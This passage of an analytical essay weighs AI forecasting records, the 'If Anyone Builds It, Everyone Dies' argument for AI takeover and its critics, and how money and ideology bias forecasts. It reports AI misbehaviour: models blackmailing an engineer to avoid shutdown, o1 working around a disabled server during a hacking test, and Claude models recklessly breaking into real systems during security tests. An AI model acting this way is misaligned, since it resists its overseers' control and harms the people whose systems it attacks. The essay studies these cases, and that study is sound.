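The two verdicts differ partly because the Ledger grades predictions on whether the event happened by the predicted date, while Todd considers how late it was. Amodei's forecast didn't come true on his schedule, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Whether it came true late depends on whose code he meant, because AI surely writes a smaller share of the code produced by all the world's programmers. The Ledger also selects the most prominent predictions, so its success rate of one in five isn't a fair estimate of how often company leaders are right.

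Todd's rule may be less reassuring for longer forecasts. Under the rule, something promised within six months takes six to 18 months, or up to three times as long as stated. In the same proportion, something promised in 2025 for 2030 could arrive anytime from 2030 to 2040. Nobody has tested the rule over such a long period, and leaders might be more accurate about products they are about to release than about AI five years away.

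### Capability and the economy

These underestimates mostly concern what AI systems can do and how quickly customers buy them. Forecasts for the whole economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and none has appeared. Furman's small estimate for data centre construction is consistent with that. Economists still disagree about whether AI explains weaker employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to it.

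AI companies could beat revenue forecasts without changing national economic figures much. Revenue of $100 billion a year is about a third of one percent of American output, and some of it comes from customers abroad.

But the economic forecasts were also easier. Employment and output usually change slowly, so a forecaster who assumes no change will be right in most years. People who expected AGI soon made the same prediction as people who doubted it. Todd himself wrote that most of the economy would probably continue "pretty much as normal for a while". If a sceptic put the probability of little economic change by 2026 at 95% and an enthusiast put it at 80%, the outcome favours the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.2, which is weak evidence of who is right about 2035.

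Forecasts already recorded should allow a harder test of accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts and 38 highly accurate forecasters between October 2025 and February 2026, along with 401 members of the public. The survey's questions for 2030 include labour force participation and the share of American output that comes from software and information services.

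### What a short record can show about the long run

The tournament's organisers hoped that short-run accuracy would help show whose long-run forecasts to trust, because experts and superforecasters disagreed widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the original results, in which experts put the risk of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6% and superforecasters put it at 1%. So far the accuracy scores haven't helped, because the correlation between a participant's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimate of each long-run risk was close to zero.

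This means that neither side can cite the tournament's accuracy scores as support for its view of extinction. Short-run skill may still be relevant. The groups in the tournament differed little in accuracy, and a real connection is hard to detect when nearly everyone scores about the same. Most of the 38 questions also had nothing to do with AI.

Long-run forecasts also depend on wording. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster in the tournament gave about a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a later survey, superforecasters put the chance of AGI at only 13%, even by 2070. The second question had more respondents and defined AGI more strictly, as AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as deeply. Even so, a journalist could cite the same group to support two quite different stories. In another of the Institute's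 surveys, respondents put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages, but at 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples of rare events.

Predictions from the 1960s are a reason for caution about moving every AI forecast earlier in response to the recent record, because forecasters then made the opposite error and expected progress too soon. Forecasters can also learn, as Todd thinks he had by the end of 2025, and correcting for mistakes they no longer make would introduce a new bias. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, summarises a report whose expert panel says that few people foresaw where AI would be today and that, at the current pace, the next five years should be just as surprising. If the panel expects those surprises to come from faster progress than people predict, it has a reason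 to predict faster progress now.

Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and domain experts gave 9%, though only five experts answered. A reader who trusts both groups equally would start at 5%. The olympiad result favours the experts by a factor of 3.7, which raises the estimate to about 7%. Treating all four AI results as independent tests would raise it only to just under 9%, because a weighted average of the two forecasts can't exceed the higher one. A reader would go above 9% only after deciding that both groups were too low. The four AI results give some reason to think so, but estimating by how much requires evidence about the AI systems themselves.

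## Can anyone be nearly sure that the outcome will be disastrous, or good?

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the risk of human extinction, but neither group thought it likely. Some well-known writers are much surer that the outcome will be disastrous, or that it will be good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The investor Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman of OpenAI have predicted abundance with similar confidence.

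The book's thesis, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, is that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Superintelligence here means AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Adler, a former OpenAI employee, points out in a review titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book doesn't predict when superintelligence will arrive, which methods will produce it or how it will kill people. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* says the book's authors believe research will inevitably produce such machines, but the thesis is conditional, so a treaty that prevented them wouldn't contradict it.

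### The argument step by step

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and don't understand what goes on inside.
2. Training a system to behave well doesn't give it the goals its developers intended, so a superintelligence would have strange goals.
3. Hardly any such goals are best served by keeping people alive and well.
4. A superintelligence could defeat humanity.
5. Developers must get its goals right on the first attempt, because nobody can correct a system that is able to kill everyone.
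6. Therefore, if anyone builds one with today's methods, everyone dies.

The first step describes how training works. A model starts as billions of random numbers, called weights. For each example, an automatic procedure works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have made the right answer more probable, and adjusts the weight accordingly. After billions of repetitions, the model gives intelligent answers without anyone needing to know why. Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepts this much, and has written that outsiders are right to feel alarmed that developers don't understand their own creations.

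For the second step, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that evolution favoured people who found energy-rich food, but did so by giving them a taste for sugar. Once people had chemistry, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. An AI trained to win people's approval might likewise find, once it had more power, that drugged people approve of everything. Yudkowsky and Soares add that some of these divergences would appear only after an AI had reflected on its goals or built successors, too late for its developers to notice. They grant that if every problem showed up early and had an easy solution, only foolish developers would cause a disaster.

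The third step doesn't require malice. Most people wish orangutans well, yet humans still clear their forests. An AI might take the resources that people use, or might remove people because they could build a rival. The book illustrates the fourth step with the Aztecs, who faced guns without knowing that such weapons were possible.

The fifth step concerns what Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between before and after. Developers can test and change an AI while it is too weak to take over, but their methods must still work once it is strong enough to do so, in conditions they could never test. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to building all at once a space probe that nobody can retrieve, a reactor whose reactions run faster than its operators can respond, and a computer defence against an intelligent attacker.

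### Predictable end states

Yudkowsky and Soares think the details of an AI disaster are unpredictable but the result is an "easy call". In a passage quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they give the example of an ice cube dropped into hot water. Nobody can calculate where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. Similarly, nobody knows which lottery numbers will come up, but your ticket will almost certainly lose. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on their If Anyone Builds It website, adds the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose moves an amateur can't predict but whose victory they can. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Belief in Intelligence* uses the example of a friend driving to the airport. A passenger can't foresee each turn but can predict where they will end up.

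These predictions are easy for different reasons. The ice melts because almost every arrangement its molecules could reach is melted, and physicists can count those arrangements. The lottery's odds follow from the number of possible tickets. Stockfish has a long record of beating people, and the rules of chess define its goal.

The chess example supports the fourth step. A superintelligence that steers the world towards a goal will probably reach it, but we can't infer from the example what that goal would be. The passenger knows where the car will end up only because the driver has said where they are going.

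The book's argument about the destination is closer to the ice cube example. It claims that only a tiny share of the goals training might produce leave room for people. Counting possibilities works when the process doesn't favour the rare ones. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so after a thorough shuffle it is practically certain not to be in sequence. A new pack often is, because the manufacturer arranged it. Training falls somewhere between shuffling and arranging. Developers select strongly but imperfectly for helpful behaviour, and they can't yet see the goals behind it. Even if few possible goals are safe, nobody can conclude that the probability of disaster is near 100% without knowing how strongly training favours the safe ones.

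There is also no record to consult, as there is with chess. Quirk looked through the book's easy calls and found one that failed. In 1972 anyone would have predicted that Vesna Vulović would die when her plane crashed, but she survived. Yudkowsky and Soares mention her as a reason for hope. Quirk agrees that AI will eventually far exceed people and that a superintelligence could defeat them, but is less persuaded that it would choose to do so, or that it wouldn't serve its makers. This distinction seems right. The book includes so much ability in its meaning of "superintelligence" that predicting one would win a conflict is close to an easy call, but the claim about its goals is not.

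### Objections to the pessimists

William MacAskill, a philosopher who takes the danger of an AI takeover seriously, wrote in a review of the book on Twitter that evolution illustrates training well enough. But he thinks it is a poor guide to how hard alignment is, that is, how hard it is to make an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. His reason is that developers try to make AI behave well in unfamiliar environments, while evolution involved no attempt to make people pursue reproduction in them. Developers can also test a system in many situations, shape it in detail, look inside it to some extent and train it away from seeking power.

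MacAskill criticizes the second step. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that these tools are real but very unlikely to be sufficient in a race to build superintelligence. He thinks the analogy shows only that the link between training and goals is complicated. He says that developers' fixes tend to hide a problem without removing its cause, and that safeguards that work in English may fail when a user switches to Portuguese. The exchange leaves the second step uncertain, because nobody has been able to try the tools on a system smarter than its makers.

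Several reviewers also deny that developers will have only one attempt. MacAskill pictures people aligning a weak AGI, then working with it to align a slightly stronger one, and so on. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, complains that the AI in the book's fictional scenario becomes dangerous through an invented technique for using many chips at once, which produces the sudden jump that moderates doubt. Clara Collier had already written in *More Was Possible* that the book leaves premises unexplained, and in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED* she argued that the book's scenario needs a radical break between the first AGI and earlier systems. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, expects the path to superintelligence to offer many opportunities to reduce the risk, and in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* he calls this his core disagreement with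 the authors.

Bensinger replies that the scenario doesn't depend on runaway progress, because its AI stalls at around human level. He imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. Eventually the general will have enough soldiers for a coup, and tests done before then won't reliably show what he will do afterwards. Bensinger also expects people and weaker AIs to make "basically none" of the necessary progress. He thinks an AI too weak to have dangerous goals of its own would probably be stumped or confidently wrong, and a stronger one might mislead the people relying on it. He says today's work is relevant but insufficient.

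MacAskill then asked how anyone could be so confident that it is insufficient, especially if developers gain extra time by restricting AI systems or making deals with them. MIRI has no good answer to this. The story of the general shows that a gap exists, but the size of the gap also matters, and a general with just enough soldiers differs little from the same general a day earlier. Suppose it takes five generations of AI to reach superintelligence. The whole chain succeeds about 90% of the time if each generation has a 98% chance of aligning the next, but only 3% of the time if each has a 50% chance. Real chains might do worse or better than this arithmetic suggests, because a flaw that one generation fails to notice could pass to all its successors. To be nearly certain of disaster, someone would have to know that the real figure is close to the lower one.

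Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never show in their book that a capable AI must come to want anything. They point to cases such as OpenAI's o1. During a hacking exercise, it found that a server it needed was off, started the server through an open port and finished the task, as if it wanted to succeed. The reviewer has since described a report by Anthropic that suggests models may be starting to want things. When models learned that a negative grade would lead to punishment for a transcript's author, they gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When a positive grade would lead to the punishment, they gave positive grades only 3% of the time. This supports the book, because nobody had asked the models to protect the authors, but the preference they showed was a kind one.

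MacAskill suggests that even a misaligned AI might be safe to live with if it disliked risk and kept its promises. Bensinger answers that seizing control can be the less risky choice, for instance when people might build a rival, and that an AI would have no incentive to keep promises once it could take over. The reply about promises is strong, but MacAskill's objection still weakens the third step, because an AI with odd goals might have some small preference for leaving people alone.

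The fourth step has critics too. Adler reports that the journalist Timothy B. Lee fully expects an AI to escape from a laboratory and spread across the internet but doubts it could cause extinction, partly because he thinks great intelligence makes less difference than the book assumes. Adler asks how anyone could be sure of such limits.

### How far the objections go

Adler condenses the argument into three claims: a superintelligence would have unintended goals, those goals would be incompatible with thriving humans, and it could kill everyone. The table shows how accepting each objection might lower the probability of the conclusion. The figures are only illustrative, and each claim's probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true.

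| Objections accepted so far | Unintended goals | Incompatible with humans | Able to kill everyone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| Developers have tools that evolution lacked | 80% | 98% | 98% | 77% |
| Gradual progress lets them correct mistakes | 50% | 98% | 98% | 48% |
| A misaligned AI may spare people or keep deals | 50% | 80% | 98% | 39% |
| Intelligence may not be enough to win | 50% | 80% | 90% | 36% |

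A reader would need to give each claim a probability above about 98% to keep the overall probability of disaster above 95%. The objection about gradual progress lowers that probability the most, and can lower it much further than the table shows if the chain works well. But a reader who partly accepts every objection can still end up with a probability that most people would find frightening.

Reviewers' estimates are lower. MIRI avoids giving a figure, but Alexander guesses it puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at around 95–99%, while his own estimate is below 25%. MacAskill has given 1–10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, depending on the definition. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the book assumes somebody builds superintelligence with current methods, while the reviewers' estimates allow for the possibility that nobody will. Lawfare lists three questions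 the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

Bensinger makes a more modest argument against what he took to be MacAskill's optimism. It seemed to him that a good outcome without any slowdown would need at least five things to go right, including easy alignment, slow enough progress and careful behaviour by even the least cautious companies. He thought it hard to be over 90% confident that all of them would, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill said that this misrepresented his views, since he wants governments to be able to slow AI down. He also said, correctly, that a 10% chance was not what the book argued for. Bensinger's argument is much easier to defend than the book's title, and it succeeds against anyone who is nearly sure that things will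 go well.

### Confident optimism

Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) argues that technology has been the main source of rising living standards and that more technology can solve any material problem. It argues that AI should bring abundance because it increases the intelligence people use to solve problems of every kind, and that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI would have prevented.

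The historical part of this argument has a lot of evidence behind it. Andreessen gives much less support for the assumption that AI will be like earlier technologies in being something that people own and direct. *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay he published a few months earlier, argues that AI has no goals because it is mathematics and computer code and isn't alive. But the chess program Stockfish isn't alive either, and it reliably steers games towards checkmate, so its opponent loses whether or not it truly wants to win. Andreessen's claim that people will die if AI is delayed also assumes that going faster would save more lives than it puts at risk, which is the point in dispute.

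Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) is more careful. It says that the takeoff towards superintelligence has begun and expects intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s. But Altman also writes that the world must first solve alignment, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available without letting any person, company or country control too much of it. He expects society to adapt quickly. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he gives a conditional claim a confident title. His good outcome depends on at least three conditions, and he says little about why they will be met.

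Solving alignment would not be enough to make his forecast come true, as MacAskill's position illustrates. MacAskill is among the book's critics who are more hopeful about avoiding an AI takeover, but he expects humanity to waste much of its future even if alignment goes well. He also worries about small groups using AI to seize power.

An optimist can reply that people have usually found and fixed the faults of new technologies while using them, and that companies learn from releasing AI gradually. Bensinger thinks this will continue until an AI becomes powerful enough for a single fault to be fatal. The optimist's reply is therefore good evidence about small accidents but weak evidence about the fatal fault that worries Bensinger.

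Quick dismissals of the danger have the same weakness. Reason calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that rests on thought experiments instead of extraordinary evidence. Alexander finds it hard to assign the steps probabilities that imply less than a 5–10% chance of the full disaster within a decade. He admits that people, himself included, routinely ignore speculative catastrophes because taking them all seriously would be inconvenient. This habit prevented an even harsher response to overpopulation, but it also left countries unprepared for COVID. He thinks warnings about AI deserve more concern than most. Quirk, using the book's own terms, says that even a reader who can't tell whether its argument survives criticism should see that a good outcome isn't an "easy call".

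### What alignment research found in 2026

The dispute about the second step is partly about whether good behaviour learned in training carries over to situations that training didn't include. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Older Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training one model on about 10,000 examples of refusing similar temptations lowered its misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the reasons for refusing lowered it to about 3%.

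The most efficient method used quite different material, conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. It nearly eliminated the misbehaviour with about a twenty-eighth of the data the closest competing method needed, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. Stories about AIs behaving admirably helped too, and the improvement persisted through further training. But training on cases similar to the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

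These results count against near-certainty of disaster, because they show that developers can influence how a model acts in situations that are new to it. They don't establish that the method will work on a superintelligence. Kutasov and colleagues call that problem unsolved and say that their audits can't rule out catastrophic behaviour. The failed method is also an example of what Bensinger calls a shallow patch, a fix that makes a problem harder to see.

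A related experiment supports both sides. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models could then adopt different values from identical training, depending on which documents they had been given. Developers can therefore steer what a model learns from its training examples. But the experiment also confirms that the same good examples are compatible with different values, as the sucralose argument implies.

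Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods generalize and others don't, but it counts against assuming that developers can already rely on the ones that do.

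*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told the setting was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi reports that a critic's complaints include a letter to Congress in which Anthropic had blamed the configuration instead of misaligned goals, a statement it later walked back.

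The incidents are hard to reconcile with the view that AI is just a tool that does what people want. A pessimist can add that the models did worst when their real situation differed from the one they had been told about, as one would expect from the gap between before and after. An optimist can answer that Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, and that recklessness in a badly configured test is very different from a plan to take over. Both readings fit the evidence, so the incidents do little to show whether the engineering problem is difficult or hopeless.

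Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire reported that most neurons in large language models have one central job, and put the share at roughly 90% in a preliminary audit of one model. Some OpenAI staff greeted this as a historic advance. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi considers the finding important but doubts it means that researchers will soon understand models fully. He thinks Yudkowsky has become only slightly less pessimistic. Researchers could know what each neuron does and still not know what the whole system will pursue. If such work did succeed, though, the book's thesis would no longer apply, because it assumes that people understand AI roughly as well as they do now.

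The other development concerns whether AI can help with alignment. In August, Anthropic described a system that searches the literature, proposes a training method, tries it and keeps what works. Digital Magazin's *Alignment sofort automatisiert* reports that the system improved benchmark results for all ten kinds of misbehaviour studied, without making the models less capable. If these improvements count as the kind of progress Bensinger meant, that is more than the "basically none" he expected. He could reply that they don't count, because a benchmark can only show the removal of faults that somebody already knows how to measure.

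Mixed results like these are most likely if alignment is hard but solvable in time. Suppose a pessimist gives that possibility 4%, with 95% for "hopeless" and 1% for "easy", and thinks the year's results are 2.5 times as probable if alignment is hard but solvable as they are in either other case. The pessimist should then raise "hard but solvable" to about 9% and lower "hopeless" to about 90%. An optimist who began with 95% for "easy" and 4% for "hard but solvable" should make the same size of change, lowering "easy" to about 90%. One year's evidence is too weak to overturn either position, but a run of similar years would make both very hard to maintain.

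Bensinger asks people who rely on AI to solve alignment what result would convince them that the plan was failing, and how early they would see it. MIRI's supporters could say what result would convince them that it was working. One such result might be alignment training that keeps working through several generations of stronger models, on tests that its developers neither designed nor saw. This would not prove that the next generation was safe, but anyone still 95% sure of disaster would need to explain why nothing learned from the earlier models would apply once AI could overpower humanity.

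## How do ideology, group membership and money distort forecasts?

People who are nearly sure of disaster and people who are nearly sure of abundance often accuse each other of believing what suits them. Critics of both groups make the same accusation against anyone who expects AGI soon. Colleagues, employers and past statements can all distort a forecast, but they do so in different ways and leave different evidence.

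### Choosing a field and choosing when to stop

People choose a field partly because of what they already believe. Suppose 10% of computer science graduates expect AGI within 20 years, and those graduates are 20 times as likely as the others to join a company that is trying to build it. About 69% of the company's recruits will then expect AGI within 20 years, although nobody has learned anything new. This selection may help explain why AGI researchers were the most optimistic group in Armstrong's collection of predictions, though they may also have known more than other people. Asking recruits for a forecast before they start work and again a year later would help separate the two explanations. If they already expected AGI soon when they arrived, selection is at work. If they came to expect it soon only after seeing unreleased models, the company may have good evidence. University departments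 that study the harms of technology probably attract people who already distrust technology companies, and the same test would work there.

Motivated stopping means searching for evidence only until it supports a welcome answer. This can distort a forecast even when every step is honest. Suppose half of all reasonable models of AI progress put AGI before 2035 and half put it later. A forecaster who hopes for an early date, tries up to three unrelated models and publishes the first that gives an early date will publish one 87.5% of the time.

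The personal p(doom) estimate that its author corrected from about 37.5% to 3.38% is a possible example. We can't know whether the author would have looked for corrections if the first answer had been 3%. A long list of mistakes that outsiders had found in one group's work would be better evidence. If nearly all the mistakes favoured the group's conclusion, its members probably checked unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. A single mistake, such as the wrong graph on the *AI 2027* website, can't show such a pattern.

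### When 300 opinions count as two

A large number of forecasters can agree because they all read the same report. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally reliable, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If each person's error has variance *σ*², the error of their average has variance

*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *n*

If the forecasters were independent, the variance would be *σ*² divided by their number. The group is therefore worth this many independent forecasters:

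effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With 300 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 300 ÷ 150.5, or about two.

| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters are worth | 300 forecasters are worth | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 300 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the errors of people in a group have a correlation of 0.5, another 300 people from that group would add almost no information, but one equally reliable person with unrelated errors would add one full independent opinion.

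The formula concerns correlation between errors, so agreement alone doesn't show that the correlation is high. Ten people may agree because all ten are right. Measuring the correlation requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known, and there are none for the date of AGI. In the meantime, readers can trace opinions to their sources. For example, several of the forecasts for 2027 depend on a single METR report about Anthropic.

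Sceptics also share sources. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, cites this figure. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites it too, and the forum essay that saw "essentially no chance" of AGI by 2032 relies on it. These three uses of the figure should count as one piece of evidence. The figure also covers only one route to AGI, so someone could agree with the 76% and still expect a new method to succeed soon.

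### Reputations and incomes

Forecasters who have named a year in public may find it embarrassing to change it. Since 1999, for example, Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029. He may have kept the date because the evidence continued to support it, or because people know him for it. Signs of a concern for reputation would be revising a forecast less than new evidence warrants, or adopting a definition of AGI that is easier to meet as the year approaches. Researchers could also test for this by comparing people's signed forecasts with their anonymous ones.

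Kokotajlo's best-known work, *AI 2027*, has a year in its title, yet during 2025 he pushed his AGI forecast back by about three years. That counts against the idea that he was protecting the date in the title. His return to 2027 is harder to interpret, since METR's evidence and concern for his reputation would both have pushed him that way.

Money gives some people a reason to prefer early dates. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks profit explains most of the talk about superintelligence. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he argues that this talk justifies enormous valuations for companies that haven't yet shown they can support themselves, citing Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. The AI Now Institute argues that investors will keep paying for data centres as long as AGI seems close. Charitable money can have a similar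 effect. Donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have paid for much research on AI safety, and O'Sullivan thinks young researchers follow the funding.

One could test whether money distorts forecasts by comparing people who have a financial stake with equally well-informed people who don't, or by checking whether companies announce earlier dates when they are raising money. The available record is consistent with this, because company leaders were the only group in Todd's comparison that mostly expected too much. But optimists are more likely to found companies, so their optimism may have come before the money.

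O'Sullivan applies his explanation to warnings as well as promises. In his account, when Sam Altman says that AGI could be dangerous, he comes across as a reluctant guardian whom the world can't do without. O'Sullivan may be right, but this means that his theory would fit almost anything a company says about AGI. What companies sacrifice is better evidence than what they say. O'Sullivan dismisses Anthropic's emphasis on safety as "elaborate safety theatre". That description would fit a company that sacrificed nothing for its precautions, but it fits OpenAI's monitoring less well, because the monitoring uses a good deal of computing power.

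### Forecasts that change the future

A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. O'Sullivan describes how investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies where they think the future is being built, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own industry. Other kinds of AI research then lose people and funds. Fisher and Severini make a similar point about competition between states.

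Forecasts can affect the outcomes they predict. Suppose the true chance of AGI by some date is 20% plus half of whatever probability the public believes. If people believe 10%, the true chance is 25%, and if they believe 80%, it is 60%. Only a forecast of 40% is exactly right when the public believes it, and it is right partly because they do. A self-fulfilling forecast can therefore be accurate, but it undermines any claim that the outcome was inevitable, since different beliefs would have led to a different probability.

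Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that warnings about AGI backfired badly. He says people who feared AGI wanted to slow AI down, but gave the companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. His evidence is mainly that these things happened after the warnings. Much stronger evidence would be records showing that officials changed a decision because of the warnings, or documents showing that investors were motivated by AGI rather than expected sales.

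Belief and money are not always enough to make a forecast come true. The AI Now Institute recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars. Its supporters expected new military abilities and feared that Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed even by its own standards. Unlike that programme, today's companies have tens of millions of customers who pay for existing products, so their growth doesn't depend on predictions alone.

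### The critics' case

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, give the most ambitious account of the ideology behind the pursuit of AGI. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these combine hopes of enhancing humanity or spreading it through space with an interest in the very long-term future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by Gebru's institute, DAIR, summarises their thesis that the values motivating much of the pursuit of AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that discriminatory attitudes from that tradition remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.

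Jaiswal (2025) sets out the argument in more detail in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru and Torres studied statements by leading figures, reporting on the financial links between organisations, and histories of eugenics. They find that the seven movements share historical roots and members, a belief in a coming utopia or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes that include a preoccupation with IQ, and great influence through wealthy supporters. They accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views, but maintain that the ideologies still drive the race.

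In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan finds the label helpful up to a point. Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about almost everything to do with AI, but both think that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant would likewise notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared assumptions as a single creed, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, since anyone who thought AI might cause extinction within 30 years would worry about it, whatever their philosophy.

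The history that Gebru and Torres trace may explain who first took AGI seriously and why certain donors funded it. It is weaker evidence that ideology drives the race to build AGI today, because a company with no interest in transhumanism could want to sell the same systems. They also argue that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify what it should and shouldn't be used for. This safety argument doesn't depend on the history or on researchers' motives.

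O'Sullivan sees calling AGI inevitable as a claim to power, because when executives say that nobody can stop progress, they mean that nobody can stop them. He also observes that people have been promising human-level AI in "a couple of decades" since the mid-twentieth century. He argues that a date that far away is close enough to attract investment and distant enough to postpone accountability. This describes many early predictions well, but it doesn't fit the recent ones. If forecasters were choosing dates to postpone accountability, they would have kept those dates distant, but the Metaculus forecast went from about 50 years away in 2020 to about seven in early 2026.

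The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, who played down the climate impact of data centres by arguing that people aren't organised to solve climate change and that AGI has a better chance of doing so. Anyone who makes this argument still has to show that AGI could overcome the political obstacles to cutting emissions, whether it arrives in 2028 or much later.

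In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) compares belief in AGI with conspiracy thinking. He says both involve a search for hidden truths, some magical thinking and a desire for transcendence, and he argues that belief in AGI serves the financial interests of powerful companies. The comparison works best for people who keep saying that AGI is near but never say how to test the claim. It also partly applies when outsiders must trust evidence they can't see, such as the material that Anthropic removed from METR's report. But conspiracy theorists usually explain away failed predictions, while Kokotajlo and Lifland publicly graded theirs and reported that progress had been slower than they forecast.

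Milton Mueller, who has studied information technology policy for four decades, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that AGI is an illusion that distracts from the real work of governing digital technology. He sees three errors in the idea: that a machine can have a general intelligence, that it would have desires and a survival instinct like a living thing, and that superior calculation would give it unlimited physical power. The third point is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes intelligence can overcome any physical limit. The second is less convincing, since a chess program can win without desires. The first depends partly on the definition of AGI and has little bearing on forecasts that define it as a list of tasks.

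In a Georgia Tech news release, Mueller also says that computer scientists often "aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology". The forecasting record is compatible with this claim. Specialists predicted test scores better than generalists did, but that is no evidence that they are good at predicting how societies will respond.

### Why a belief's origin does not refute it

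Even if all these critics are right about motives, it doesn't follow that AGI is far away, because people with an incentive to make a prediction can still be right.

Bayes' rule shows how much to discount an umbrella seller's forecast. Suppose she predicts rain on 95% of the mornings before wet days and on 90% of the mornings before dry ones. Her prediction of rain then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which should raise a 30% estimate of the chance of rain to about 31%. Her bias makes this prediction nearly useless as evidence, but it doesn't make rain less likely or change what the clouds indicate. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more attention than one in its favour. If she predicts a dry day, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.10, or one half, and the estimate falls from 30% to about 18%.

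Evidence of bias therefore matters most when a forecast depends on trust. If a company leader gives a date without reasons, their incentives are a good reason to disregard it. The motives of METR's staff matter much less when it publishes task results that other people can check. Bias can also affect which questions people ask and which results they publish, so anyone checking a group's work also has to consider what it left out.

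### Sceptics and officials

Marcus also has a stake in the debate. In summer 2025 he listed weaknesses of language models, including planning, causal reasoning, hallucination and stable models of the world. He wrote that expecting all these problems to be solved within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". He traced one weakness on the list back to an analysis he had published in 1998, so a good deal of his reputation depends on that weakness being real.

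The earliest deadline is still more than six months away. Because he said "all", he could turn out to be right even if AI transformed the economy, as long as one problem remained. He also said in the list that he saw no evidence of AI outcompeting human scientists except in menial work. That was defensible at the time, but AI's proofs in mathematics have since made it out of date. He did make the list easy to check by reprinting it in 2026. Although he is a sceptic, he wants society to work much harder on AI safety and says that even 10 to 20 years isn't long.

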